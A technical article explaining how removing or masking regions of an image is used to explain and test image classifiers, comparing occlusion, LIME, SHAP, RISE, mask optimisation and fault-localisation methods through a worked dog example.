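# Explaining Image Classifiers by Removing Regions, and Testing Them with the Results

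## What it means to remove part of an image

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "washbasin". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their rules from labelled examples. Because no person writes those rules, anyone who wants to know which parts of a picture a network relies on has to experiment. A common experiment is to remove part of the picture, run the network again and compare the two predictions. Researchers use this to explain single predictions, and software testers can use it to look for faults.

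*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) uses a photograph of a dog held by its owner to introduce the idea of removing part of an image. Photographs of pets often include people, so a network may have learned to treat a human arm as evidence for "dog". To check, one can cover the owner and see whether the prediction changes. Covering the dog's head, body and paws in turn suggests which parts of the animal matter most to the prediction.

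The class score is the quantity to watch when part of an image is removed. The network takes in an image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), and returns a score for each label. A last step usually converts these raw outputs, or logits, into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as the network's confidence in each label. The network predicts the label with the highest score.

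### Two kinds of network

Most experiments on removal use one of two network designs. One is the convolutional network, which slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds the results to produce a map of where a pattern such as an edge occurs. Further layers do the same to the maps, and the last layer turns them into class scores.

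*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer. The model cuts an image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers (a token) with a code for its position. In every layer, self-attention combines each token with information from all the others. The network computes the class scores from one extra token that represents the whole image. Unlike a convolutional network, which has the neighbourhood structure of images built into every layer, a transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data.

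A convolutional network cannot process an image with missing pixels, because each filter multiplies every one of its weights by an input value. A transformer works on a set of tokens, so Jain and colleagues remove patches by leaving out their tokens.

### The masking equation

Write x for the original picture and z for a mask, a map with 1 at every pixel to keep and 0 at every pixel to remove. The picture that goes back into the classifier is

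x′ = z ⊙ x + (1 − z) ⊙ r

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and r, the infill, is a second image that supplies the replacement pixels. The original pixel stays where z is 1, because the second term is zero, and the pixel from r replaces it where z is 0, because the first term is zero. The removed pixels form a region, even if they don't touch one another.

Dropping the second term still leaves an infill, because the product z ⊙ x sets every removed pixel to zero, and zero is a colour. It is black in an untreated picture and the average colour in a system that first subtracts the average. No colour is neutral. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) points out that a green patch may count as evidence for grass and so raise the score of animals that often appear on grass, such as giraffes. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that a ResNet50V2,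 a widely used convolutional network, gives some standard infills a confident label even when they make up the whole picture.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe the difficulty in general terms. A trained classifier f is a function of all its inputs, so predicting from only some of them requires a different function, F, which accepts any subset of the pixels and ignores the rest. Training does not produce such a function, but choosing a fixed r defines one, because F can then be the output of f on the kept pixels together with r. A different r gives a different F, so two people who remove the same owner, one with black and the other with grey, are strictly speaking querying two different functions. Blurring does not meet the definition of F, because a blurred patch still carries information from the pixels it replaced.

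The word "remove" is also ambiguous. Removing the owner can mean showing a scene without the owner, or hiding the owner's part of the same scene from the classifier. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) uses the second meaning and defines the result as the classifier's average prediction over everything that could plausibly fill the gap, given the rest of the picture. The two meanings differ for the dog photograph because a dog at chest height with nothing under it is most plausibly in somebody's arms, so a good guess at the hidden content may well include a person.

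Leaving out tokens avoids the need for r, but it works only in transformers and can remove only whole patches. It also gives the network fewer tokens than usual, so it is still only one way of defining F.

### Deletion and preservation

Two questions can guide the choice of mask. The deletion question is: what is the smallest region whose removal changes the prediction? The preservation question is: what is the smallest region that keeps the prediction when everything else goes? Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, turn each into a search over masks. With s(x′) for the score of the class of interest, the two searches are

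- deletion: minimise s(x′) + λ × (number of pixels removed)
- preservation: minimise −s(x′) + λ × (number of pixels kept)

The constant λ sets how much change in the score offsets one more pixel. In practice, Fong and Vedaldi let the mask take values between 0 and 1 so that a computer can adjust it gradually. The pixel count then becomes a sum.

The answer to the deletion question is a region that is necessary for the prediction, and the answer to the preservation question is a region that is sufficient for it. Both hold only for the infill used. The two regions can look very different, because an image can contain evidence for the same class in several places. Dabkowski and Gal found that part of one seal's face, with its whiskers, was enough for a classifier to predict "seal" with over 90% confidence, although a person would struggle to recognise the animal from it. They had to remove a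 much larger region to destroy the prediction, since the classifier could still have recognised any seal left in the image.

How small a sufficient region can be depends on what counts as keeping the prediction. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, show a photograph that a ResNet50 labels "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A very small region keeps the label, but with a confidence of 0.04, which can still be the top score when a thousand labels share the total. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) is stricter, requiring the region to reach at least 90% of the original score with the rest of the picture blurred. For the washbasin that would be 0.54, far above the small region's score. Even under this rule, a single photograph often has several sufficient regions, each minimal in that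 no part of it is sufficient alone. If we say that a classifier "uses" one of them, it might still have done equally well with another.

Restoring more of the original picture around a sufficient region can change the label. A classifier for which this never happens is monotonic, and for such a classifier every sufficient region must overlap every necessary one. Otherwise, removing the necessary region would leave the sufficient region intact, and the label would not change. Real image classifiers are not monotonic. Kelly and Chockler found a region of a ladybug photograph that a ResNet50 labels "ladybug" on its own. Adding at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the label to "eft", a young newt, although the complete photograph is again labeled "ladybug". A region's sufficiency is therefore specific to one masked picture. Kelly and Chockler also define a stronger kind of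 sufficient region, which must keep the label across a whole set of masked pictures made with different infills.

### Three choices in every removal method

The infill is only one of the decisions behind a removal experiment. Covert and colleagues went through 26 published explanation methods and showed that three choices specify each of them:

1. how the method removes features, for example by setting pixels to zero or by drawing replacements from a generative model;
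2. which behaviour of the model it measures, for example the score of one class or the error against the true label;
3. how it summarises the effects, for example as a score for each region or as a single most influential region.

The second choice can considerably change which regions seem to matter. Chang and colleagues measure log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the confidence in the class. If covering the owner lowers the confidence in "dog" only from 0.999 to 0.99, the log-odds still drop from 6.9 to 4.6. Researchers who measure confidence would therefore conclude that the owner is irrelevant, though they might not if they measured log-odds.

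The third choice, how to summarise, is necessary because nobody can look at every combination of regions. A picture cut into 50 regions has 2⁵⁰ possible masks, about a quadrillion. Deletion and preservation each summarise by returning a single region. Other methods return an attribution map, which scores every pixel or region by its contribution.

Two well-known methods that produce such maps show how the scheme works. Occlusion sets one region at a time to zero, measures the class score and records the drop. In a shorter paper, *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (2020), the same three authors write the score of region i as

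aᵢ = u(D) − u(D without i)

where D is the full set of regions and u is the behaviour under measurement. If "dog" scores 0.9 on the whole photograph and 0.6 with the owner blacked out, the owner's attribution is 0.3. LIME, in its version for images, also measures the class score, but it replaces removed pieces with a default value such as grey and summarises differently. It first divides the picture into superpixels, small patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then removes many combinations of them and fits a simple formula that adds up one weight for each superpixel still present. The weights are the explanation.

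Occlusion and LIME differ in their infill and their summary, so their maps can disagree about the owner even when the classifier has done nothing odd. The three choices are independent, and any combination gives a workable method. Readers therefore need to know all three to tell what the numbers in a map mean.

### Explanation and test

An attribution of 0.3 for the owner describes the classifier's behavior but doesn't show that the classifier is wrong. Judging that requires a test oracle, which *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of software testing, defines as a mechanism that determines whether a program's output for a given input is correct. A tester might decide in advance that the label must stay "dog" when the owner is removed. The classifier passes this test because "dog" still scores 0.6, so no other label can score higher.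 It fails under a rule that allows the score to drop by at most 0.1. Both rules would be wrong if the original label were "person holding a dog", because removing the owner changes the correct answer.

Rules of this kind save a good deal of labelling, because one rule can be applied to any number of pictures. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) describes the approach, which is called metamorphic testing and dates from 1998. The tester states how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way, instead of stating the correct output for every input. These tests can also raise false alarms. When Terragni's group checked 937 apparent failures of language models by hand, about 62% were real. One known source of false alarms is edits that unintentionally change the meaning of a text. The counterpart in the dog photograph would be a mask that removes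 half of the dog along with the owner's arms.

In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) formally define spurious features, and use a generative model to edit features of a picture where other researchers mask regions. A feature is relevant to the task if changing it alone can change the true label, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature is spurious if, for some pair of pictures that differ only in that feature, the logit of the class in question differs by more than a threshold τ. In their example, where the task is to detect glasses, changing the eyebrows, the facial expression or the sunlight lowered the classifier's confidence and sometimes flipped its answer. These measurements show that the eyebrows influenced the classifier, but the judgement that they should not have depends on the definition of the task.

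An explanation is wrong when it misidentifies what the classifier relied on. This can happen when the infill itself changes the classifier's score, an effect that Jain and colleagues named missingness bias. A tester who relies on such an explanation may then blame the classifier for an effect of their own change to the image.

### Why accuracy does not settle the question

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on held-out images, which they kept out of training. These normally come from the same collection as the training images and contain the same coincidences. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a dataset in which polar bears are the only class with snow. A classifier that detects snow and ignores the bear can label every polar bear correctly, so accuracy on that collection cannot distinguish it from a classifier that recognises bears.

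Snow is a shortcut here, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label describes. Researchers have documented models for chest X-rays and skin lesions that relied heavily on artefacts of the data instead of clinical signs. Rare shortcuts are especially hard to see, because relying on one that occurs in 1% of the test pictures can change accuracy by at most one percentage point. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) demonstrated this with a dataset derived from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The shortcut had minimal effect on accuracy, but a summary of attributions by region revealed it. Chen and colleagues also found spurious features that models' high accuracy had hidden.

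To test whether a network relies on the bear or the snow, one needs pictures that show one without the other, and masking can produce them. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) does this with pictures of clothing to which the experimenters had added a shortcut: a coloured patch, a photographic background or a colour cast. One set of test pictures keeps the garment and fills everything else with the average value of the dataset. A second set keeps only the shortcut, which always matches the class, so a network that relies on it completely could score 100% with no garment in the picture. Both sets can be used to answer the preservation question for a part of the picture chosen in advance. Where the experimenters had added no shortcut, the second kind of picture contains only the average fill, so the clothing cannot be the reason if the network still favours one garment over another.

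## Scoring regions by removing them

In the clothing experiment, the testers knew which regions to remove because they had added the shortcut themselves. With an ordinary classifier, nobody knows the important regions beforehand, so a tester has to remove many regions, alone or in combination, and use the scores to infer which ones matter. Several methods do this, and they can produce different results for the same picture even with the same infill.

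An invented example shows why. A picture of a dog has three regions of equal size: the head, the body and the grass. The classifier gives "dog" a score of 0.9 if the head or the body is visible, and 0.1 otherwise. Three regions allow 2³ = 8 masks. Six leave the head or the body in view and score 0.9. The other two, which keep only the grass or nothing, score 0.1. A correct explanation would be that either part of the dog is enough and the grass is irrelevant.

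### Occlusion with a sliding patch

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, occluded parts of a picture by sliding a grey square across all of it, and recorded the classifier's output at each position. The distance between consecutive positions is called the stride.

Sliding a patch of side p across a square picture of side W with a stride of s takes ((W − p)/s + 1)² calls to the classifier, plus one for the whole picture. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a 64-pixel patch and a stride of 8 on pictures 224 pixels wide, which gives 21² = 441 positions.

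In Zeiler and Fergus's picture of a pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face with the square sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the top label. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the network's fifth layer responded to text on the car, but the class score depended most on the wheel. The region that most activates a feature map can therefore differ from the region whose removal most lowers the class score.

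In the invented example, occlusion gives the head 0 because the body is still visible and the score stays at 0.9. The body gets 0 for the same reason, and the grass also gets 0. A tester could wrongly conclude that the classifier uses nothing in the picture. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain that this kind of result occurs because occlusion measures only what a patch adds to the rest of the picture. It doesn't test the patch in smaller combinations. Occlusion can therefore miss shortcuts, since the grass would still get 0 if it were also enough by itself.

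### LIME

LIME removes several regions at once, so it can notice evidence that occlusion misses. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to imitate the classifier near one picture with a formula simple enough to read. For a picture with d superpixels, the sampling and the fit work as follows:

1. Draw N random masks. For each, draw the number of superpixels to keep, then draw which ones, and run the classifier on the masked picture.
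2. Give each masked picture a weight π = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width that the user sets. Pictures close to the original count for more.
3. Select at most K superpixels with the lasso, a regression method that pushes weak weights to zero, and fit their weights by least squares.

With zᵢ equal to 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if it is not, and with a constant term w₀, the fit minimises

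Σ π(z) × [s(x′) − w₀ − w₁z₁ − … − w_d z_d]²

where the sum runs over the N masks. The cost is N calls. Petsiuk and colleagues used 1,000, the number in the published LIME code, while Fong and Vedaldi give 5,000. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, a large convolutional network of the time.

Fitting the formula to all eight masks of the dog picture, weighted equally, gives weights of 0.4 for the head, 0.4 for the body and 0 for the grass, with a constant of 0.3. These weights rank the regions sensibly, but the formula's predictions are off. It predicts 1.1 for the whole picture (the true score is 0.9), 0.7 without the head (true score 0.9) and 0.3 without either part of the dog (true score 0.1). A tester who reads the head's weight as the effect of covering only the head would expect the score to fall by 0.4, but it would stay at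 0.9.

The error arises because a sum of weights cannot represent "either one is enough". Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the picture. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the sampled masks and showing the user the result, which in the example would be an error of 0.2 on every mask. They also mention behaviour that no set of superpixels can capture, such as labelling sepia-toned pictures "retro".

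The width σ can also change the scores. Suppose each removed region multiplies a picture's weight by q. A weighted fit over the eight masks then gives the head a score of 0.8 × q/(1 + q). This is 0.4 when q = 1 and all masks count equally, but 0.07 when q = 0.1. As q approaches 0, pictures missing more than one region stop affecting the fit, and LIME's scores approach the same zeros that occlusion gives.

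### Shapley values over superpixels

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaced LIME's adjustable weighting with one derived from a short list of requirements. Their method, SHAP, gives each region its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the regions are the players and the class score is the payoff. Write v(S) for the score when only the regions in the set S are visible. With d regions in all, the Shapley value of region i is

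φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of regions in S. The second bracket is what region i adds to S. The first is the probability that exactly the regions in S come before i when someone uncovers the regions in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average rise in the score at the moment region i appears.

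In the dog picture, the head appears before the body in half of all orders, and the score then rises from 0.1 to 0.9. In the other half, the body is already visible and the head adds nothing, so its average contribution is 0.4. The body also gets 0.4, and the grass gets 0.

These values add up to 0.8, the difference between the scores for the whole picture and the fully masked one. This property is called completeness. As Sarpong and Commey recount, Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this formula satisfies completeness and three other properties: interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, and the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares for each game.

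Even so, Shapley values do not reveal how the regions work together. Three quite different classifiers would all give the head 0.4:

| When the classifier recognises the dog | Score without the head | Occlusion score of the head | Shapley value of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head or body is enough | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Each part adds 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Head and body must both be visible | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

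A tester who has only the Shapley values cannot predict what will happen when the head is covered, and might report a fault when the classifier's score doesn't change. If a region's occlusion score is well below its Shapley value, other regions can substitute for it, and if the occlusion score is well above, the region contributes mainly in combination with others.

The exact formula requires the score for all 2ᵈ masks, which is 1,048,576 calls for 20 superpixels. Sarpong and Commey call exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 superpixels. An alternative is to sample orders. With 50 superpixels, each order requires 49 new masked pictures, so 100 orders take about 4,900 calls.

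Kernel SHAP takes another route. It keeps LIME's regression but gives a mask with k visible regions the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of masks with k visible regions. Masks that show almost everything or almost nothing get the largest weights. For the whole picture and the fully masked one the weight is infinite, which in practice means that the formula has to match those two scores exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that this regression over all masks returns the Shapley values. With a sample of masks it returns an estimate, and it needs fewer calls than estimating each region separately to a similar accuracy.

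For the dog picture, the equal-weight fit matches the Shapley values only because there are just two useful regions. If a tail were also enough by itself, the three parts of the dog would each have a Shapley value of 0.27, but an equal-weight fit would give each of them 0.2. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared the Shapley weights with LIME's exponential ones and found that the choice of weights significantly changes how a non-linear effect is divided among the features. Two tools that fit a linear formula to the same masked pictures can therefore produce different maps.

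### RISE

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, needs neither superpixels nor a regression. It scores a pixel by the average class score over random masks that keep the pixel:

1. Draw a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 1 with probability p = 0.5, and otherwise to 0.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the picture, blending between neighbouring cells so that the mask has no sharp edges.
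3. Cut out a piece the size of the picture at a random offset.
4. Multiply the picture by the mask, so that removed areas turn black, and run the classifier.
5. Repeat N times and add up the masks, each multiplied by the score it produced.

For pixel u the result is

RISE(u) = [1/(pN)] × Σ s(x′) × M(u)

where M(u) is the value of the mask at that pixel and the sum runs over the N masks. Petsiuk and colleagues used 8,000 masks for ResNet50 and 4,000 for VGG16, another convolutional network. They avoided masking each pixel independently because slight changes to many single pixels can cause large swings in the score, and because the number of possible masks would be enormous.

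The method can produce a separate map for each label. Petsiuk and colleagues applied it to a photograph of several sheep in which a ResNet50 also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. They suggest that the network had seen few black sheep in training. A tester could check this explanation with more pictures of black sheep.

If RISE keeps each region of the dog picture half the time, it gives 0.9 for the head, 0.9 for the body and 0.7 for the grass. The grass gets 0.7 because three quarters of the masks that keep it also keep some of the dog. A tester who treats everything above 0.5 as important would wrongly report that the classifier relies on grass. The average score over all masks is also 0.7, and subtracting it leaves 0.2 for the head, 0.2 for the body and 0 for the grass. A classifier that ignored its input and always returned 0.9 would get a RISE score of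 0.9 everywhere. RISE values are therefore meaningful only relative to the average over all masks, and comparing the raw values of two pictures can be misleading.

### Optimising a mask

The methods so far choose their masks without using the results. Fong and Vedaldi's meaningful perturbation instead adjusts a single mask step by step to answer the deletion or the preservation question. Each step uses the gradient, which measures how a small change in each mask value would affect the score. The method therefore needs access to the network's internals, whereas occlusion, LIME, SHAP and RISE need only its outputs.

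For deletion, the full version of the loss is

λ₁ × Σ (1 − z(u)) + λ₂ × Σ |∇z(u)|^β + average of s(x′) over small shifts

The first term is the size penalty, and the second is a smoothness penalty, which penalises ragged masks more than smooth ones. In the second term, ∇z(u) is the difference between the mask at pixel u and at its neighbours. The third term averages the class score over random shifts of up to three pixels between the picture and the mask. Fong and Vedaldi set λ₁ to 0.0001, λ₂ to 0.01 and β to 3, and used a blurred copy of the picture as infill. They ran 300 steps, each with one forward pass through the network for the score and one backward pass for the gradient.

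On a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask removed a spoon and left a jar full of sauce mostly intact. Fong and Vedaldi then blurred each object by hand and confirmed that the spoon mattered more. They looked through some of the training pictures for that class and found more spoons than jars. This kind of result is the most useful to a tester because it suggests a specific shortcut to test.

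The smallest deletion region in the dog picture is the head plus the body, since the score drops only when both are removed. The smallest preservation region is either the head or the body alone. Both results are correct, but either one can mislead a tester who runs only one search. A tester who sees only the deletion region might conclude that the classifier needs both parts and will fail on a dog whose head is out of view. A tester who sees only the head as the preservation region might conclude that the classifier ignores the body. Running both searches guards against these mistakes, because a large deletion region and a small preservation region together indicate that the picture contains interchangeable evidence.

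The size penalty can also make the deletion search return an empty map. Suppose the penalty is λ for each removed region. Removing the head and the body lowers the score by 0.8 and adds a penalty of 2λ, so it is worthwhile only if λ is below 0.4. With λ = 0.5, the best deletion mask removes nothing. The preservation search would still keep one part of the dog, because doing so raises the score by 0.8 and adds a penalty of only 0.5.

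The starting point matters too. Removing the head alone does not lower the score, so a search that starts from the whole picture and removes one region at a time would stop at once. Fong and Vedaldi instead start by blurring a disc in the centre of the picture, just large enough to cause 99% of the drop in score that blurring the whole picture would cause.

### Why a free mask can become an adversarial pattern

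Without the smoothness penalty, the search often finds a mask that makes the classifier fail without hiding the object. Such a mask creates an adversarial pattern, which is a change to a picture, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes a network give a wrong answer. The mask can do this because it controls how much infill goes into each pixel, and the gradient shows which way to adjust each mask value to lower the score. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 mask values. If adjusting each one lowers the score by only 0.00001, and the effects add up, the total drop is about 0.5.

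Fong and Vedaldi show two such masks. One adds structured swirls along the rim of a cup, and the other leaves a pole intact but adds sharp artefacts to the sky. Both altered pictures made the classifier fail, but they don't show how it uses the cup or the pole in ordinary photographs. Constant colours and noise produced these artefacts more easily than blur did, because they allow sharper contrasts.

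The remedy is to remove the mask's fine detail. Fong and Vedaldi optimise a 28 by 28 grid of values, which they enlarge and blur before applying it. The random shifts help because a pattern that depends on exact alignment with the pixels stops working when the picture moves. As a check, they smoothed their finished masks further, turned them into black-and-white shapes and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet pictures. The simplified masks still lowered the scores quickly, whether the infill was blur, noise or a constant colour. That would be unlikely if the original masks had relied on fine patterns.

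Preservation searches seem less prone to artefacts. Chang and colleagues found more artefacts in deletion maps and suspect that deletion is an easier task, because it succeeds if the picture moves towards any of the 999 other ImageNet classes, while preservation has to keep the score of one particular class high. They used preservation for their main experiments with FIDO, a mask search that fills the removed regions with an inpainter. ReX looks for a small sufficient region using only the classifier's outputs, without gradients.

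### Fixing the area in advance

Meaningful perturbation leaves the user to choose the two penalty weights. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object that a class score, an area and a degree of smoothness have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, with no clear way to compare them. Their alternative is to fix the area and search only for the highest score:

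- for each area a, find the mask that keeps a fraction a of the picture and gives the highest score s(x′)
- report the smallest a for which that score reaches a chosen threshold

They call the result an extremal perturbation. If the search has found the best mask at every size, no smaller mask of the same kind can reach the threshold, which one good mask alone could not show.

To hold the area fixed, Fong and colleagues sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with an ideal list. For an area of 20%, that list is 80% zeros followed by 20% ones. They penalize the squared difference between the two lists so heavily that the mask can hardly deviate from the ideal. They guarantee smoothness by building the mask from overlapping soft-edged discs. Each pixel takes approximately the highest value among the discs that cover it, so the mask can reach 1 but cannot change faster than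 the edge of a disc.

Fong and colleagues ran 1,600 steps for each of six areas (5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the picture), for a total of 9,600 forward and backward passes, more than any other method at the settings above. The reported minimum can only be one of these six sizes, so if 10% fails and 20% succeeds, the true minimum could lie anywhere in between. For a picture of a porcupine classified by VGG16, a region of about 15% scored higher than the whole picture, so the rest of the picture had slightly lowered the score for "porcupine".

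In the dog picture, keeping one third of the area is enough. The head and the body tie for the best mask, so small numerical details of the search decide which one the tester sees. At two thirds, the mask must keep two regions, and head plus grass scores 0.9, the same as head plus body. The grass can therefore appear merely because the mask had extra area to fill. A tester should look at the smallest sufficient area and be suspicious of anything that appears only in larger masks.

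Fong and colleagues also describe a hybrid objective, which is the score with only the region visible minus the score with only the region removed. The head alone gets 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and the head plus the body gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. At two thirds of the area, the hybrid therefore selects the whole dog and leaves out the grass.

### Patch size, number of superpixels, samples and seeds

The score drops only when a patch covers all the interchangeable evidence. In the dog picture, a patch over the head and body lowers the score by 0.8, but occlusion also credits that drop to any grass under the patch. It makes sense to use several patch sizes, such as 16, 32 and 64 pixels on a 224-pixel picture. If a region scores only under the larger patches, the evidence probably extends beyond it. Halving the stride only moves the same patch in smaller steps, and it roughly quadruples the number of calls.

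No patch size helps if the interchangeable regions are far apart. A quick check is to score every region twice, by removing it alone and by keeping it alone. The dog's head scores 0 when removed and 0.8 when kept, which reveals the redundancy. With 50 superpixels, this takes 102 calls to the classifier, including the whole picture and the fully masked one. Removing every pair of superpixels takes another 1,225.

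The number of superpixels involves a similar compromise. Large ones may combine part of the dog with part of the grass, so that no score can separate them. Small ones split the evidence into so many pieces that removing any one changes nothing. They also need more samples, because 1,000 masks give LIME about 20 per weight for 50 superpixels but only 5 for 200. About 50 is a reasonable start for a photograph with one main object. Petsiuk and colleagues criticise LIME because superpixels may not match the regions that matter. Repeating the analysis with a second segmentation shows whether a finding depends on where the boundaries fall.

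For methods that sample, the random error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many calls. In the dog example, the head's Shapley value estimated from 100 random orders is typically off by about 0.04 from the exact value of 0.4. The grass's RISE score is typically off by 0.09 from the exact value of 0.7 with 100 masks, and by 0.014 with 4,000. Part of that error comes from dividing by pN, the expected number of masks that keep the region. Dividing by the actual number reduces the error at 100 masks to 0.05 without extra calls.

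The random seed, the number that starts the random generator, determines which masks a program draws. Fixing it makes a result repeatable, but the result can still depend on which masks happened to be drawn. Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because of its weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined LIME for this problem and concluded that its explanations carry uncertainty that users should not overlook. Petsiuk and colleagues ran RISE three times and found almost identical quality scores, but those scores are averages over a large set of pictures and can stay constant while individual maps change. Their failure cases include maps with a noisy background, which they attribute partly to the limited number of masks.

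Five to ten runs with different seeds are usually enough to reveal trouble. Typical signs are:

- regions that swap places in the ranking
- small weights that change sign
- speckles in the background that move from run to run
- an optimised mask that jumps from one part of the object to another

More samples will reduce the first three but may not reduce the jump. If a preservation search returns the head in some runs and the body in others, both answers are right, and more computation won't make the runs converge on one. Averaging the masks would produce a faint head and a faint body, a picture that was not tested in any run, so it is better to report both regions.

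If two seeds produce different top-ranked regions, the result is not yet stable enough to base a test on. A practical rule is to double the number of samples until the regions chosen for testing stay the same across seeds, and to report the spread along with the scores.

### How a 2026 survey classifies the methods, and what to report

Sarpong and Commey sort attribution methods into four families. Occlusion, LIME, RISE, meaningful perturbation and extremal perturbation belong to the perturbation family. SHAP belongs to the Shapley family, even though Kernel SHAP and LIME both use the same regression. The other two families use gradients. One passes them, or a similar quantity, back through the network, and the other adds them up along a path from a baseline picture to the original, as integrated gradients does. Their literature search ended in April 2025, so the survey does not cover the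 newest methods.

The classification also lists each method's mathematical properties. Shapley values are complete, LIME's weights are complete only with the Shapley weighting, and occlusion and RISE scores are not complete. For the dog picture, the occlusion scores add up to 0 and the RISE scores to 2.5, while the change in the score is 0.8. An occlusion or RISE map therefore does not show each region's share of the prediction.

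Maps often differ in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment by Krishna and colleagues with six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). They argue that we can learn about the classifier from such a difference only if the methods share the same infill, choice of masks and output. The dog example supports their argument, since its maps differed only because the methods combined the same scores in different ways. Before interpreting a difference, they advise checking that both methods explain the same score over the same regions, comparing the infills, and measuring each method's sampling error.

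To make such checks possible, the survey proposes a ten-item reporting checklist. Applied to experiments that remove regions from images, it asks for the following:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| R1 | The classifier, its training data, and the output measured, such as a logit or a probability |
| R2 | What counts as a region (pixels, patches or superpixels), and any smoothing, clipping or rescaling of the map |
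| R3 | The baseline value or other source of the infill |
| R4 | What "removed" means, and how the masks are distributed |
| R5 | How the program chose the masks, for example by random orders or Shapley weights |
| R6 | Which mathematical properties, such as completeness, the method has and lacks |
| R7 | The number of samples or steps, the seeds, and the spread between runs |
| R8 | Whether the map changes when the network's weights or its training labels are randomised |
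| R9 | At least one measure of how well the map matches the classifier's behaviour, and one of its stability |
| R10 | The known weaknesses of the method that apply in this case |

Sarpong and Commey present the list as a proposal, and no standards body has adopted it. For testing, R1 to R5 and R7 are the most urgent, because without them nobody can repeat the experiment or tell whether a second map was made to answer the same question. The list has no separate entry for the penalty weights or the starting point of an optimised mask. Both belong in the report, since a slightly higher penalty per region changed the deletion map of the dog from the whole animal to an empty picture.

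## Finding a smallest deciding region with software-testing methods

A tester often needs only one region that decides the label, and not a score for every region. Software engineers face a similar problem when a program fails on a long input. Usually only a small part of the input or a few lines of code are responsible, and the engineers find them by running the program many times. This search is called fault localisation. Several research groups have applied its methods to image classifiers, using the following analogy:

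| Debugging a program | Probing a classifier |
|---|---|
| One run on one test input | One prediction for one masked picture |
| The run passes | The label stays the same |
| The run fails | The label changes |
| The smallest combination of settings that causes the failure | The smallest region whose removal changes the label |

"Failure" here means only that the label changed. The change can be correct, for example when the mask hides the whole dog, and deciding whether it is correct requires a test oracle.

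In the invented dog picture with its head, body and grass, suppose that "dog" is the top label at a score of 0.9 but not at 0.1. Six of the eight masks then pass, and the two that hide both the head and the body fail.

### DeepCover: ranking pixels by passes and failures

Statistical fault localisation ranks the lines of a program by how often they run in failing tests compared with passing ones. Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization*, applied the idea to pixels in a tool called DeepCover. For each pixel, the tool needs four counts over a set of masked pictures:

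- a: the pixel is masked and the label changes
- b: the pixel is masked and the label stays
- c: the pixel is visible and the label changes
- d: the pixel is visible and the label stays

One of the four ranking formulas in DeepCover, named after the zoologist Ochiai, is

score = a / √((a + c) × (a + b))

Over the eight masks of the dog picture, the head has a = 2, b = 2 and c = 0, so its score is 2/√8 = 0.71. The body also gets 0.71, and the grass gets 0.35. The other three formulas produce the same order. The paper's definitions have "visible" where the ones used here have "masked". This is probably a mistake in the paper, because its wording would give the head a score of 0 and rank the grass first.

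DeepCover creates its test pictures by masking randomly chosen pixels, starting with a fifth of the picture. It masks a smaller share after a test that changes the label (a failure) and a larger share after one that doesn't (a pass). This keeps passes and failures roughly balanced, following a rule of thumb from software debugging. After 2,000 tests, the tool ranks the pixels and adds them to a blank picture, highest-ranked first, until the original label returns. The added pixels form a sufficient region, but not always a minimal one, since later pixels may make an earlier one unnecessary.

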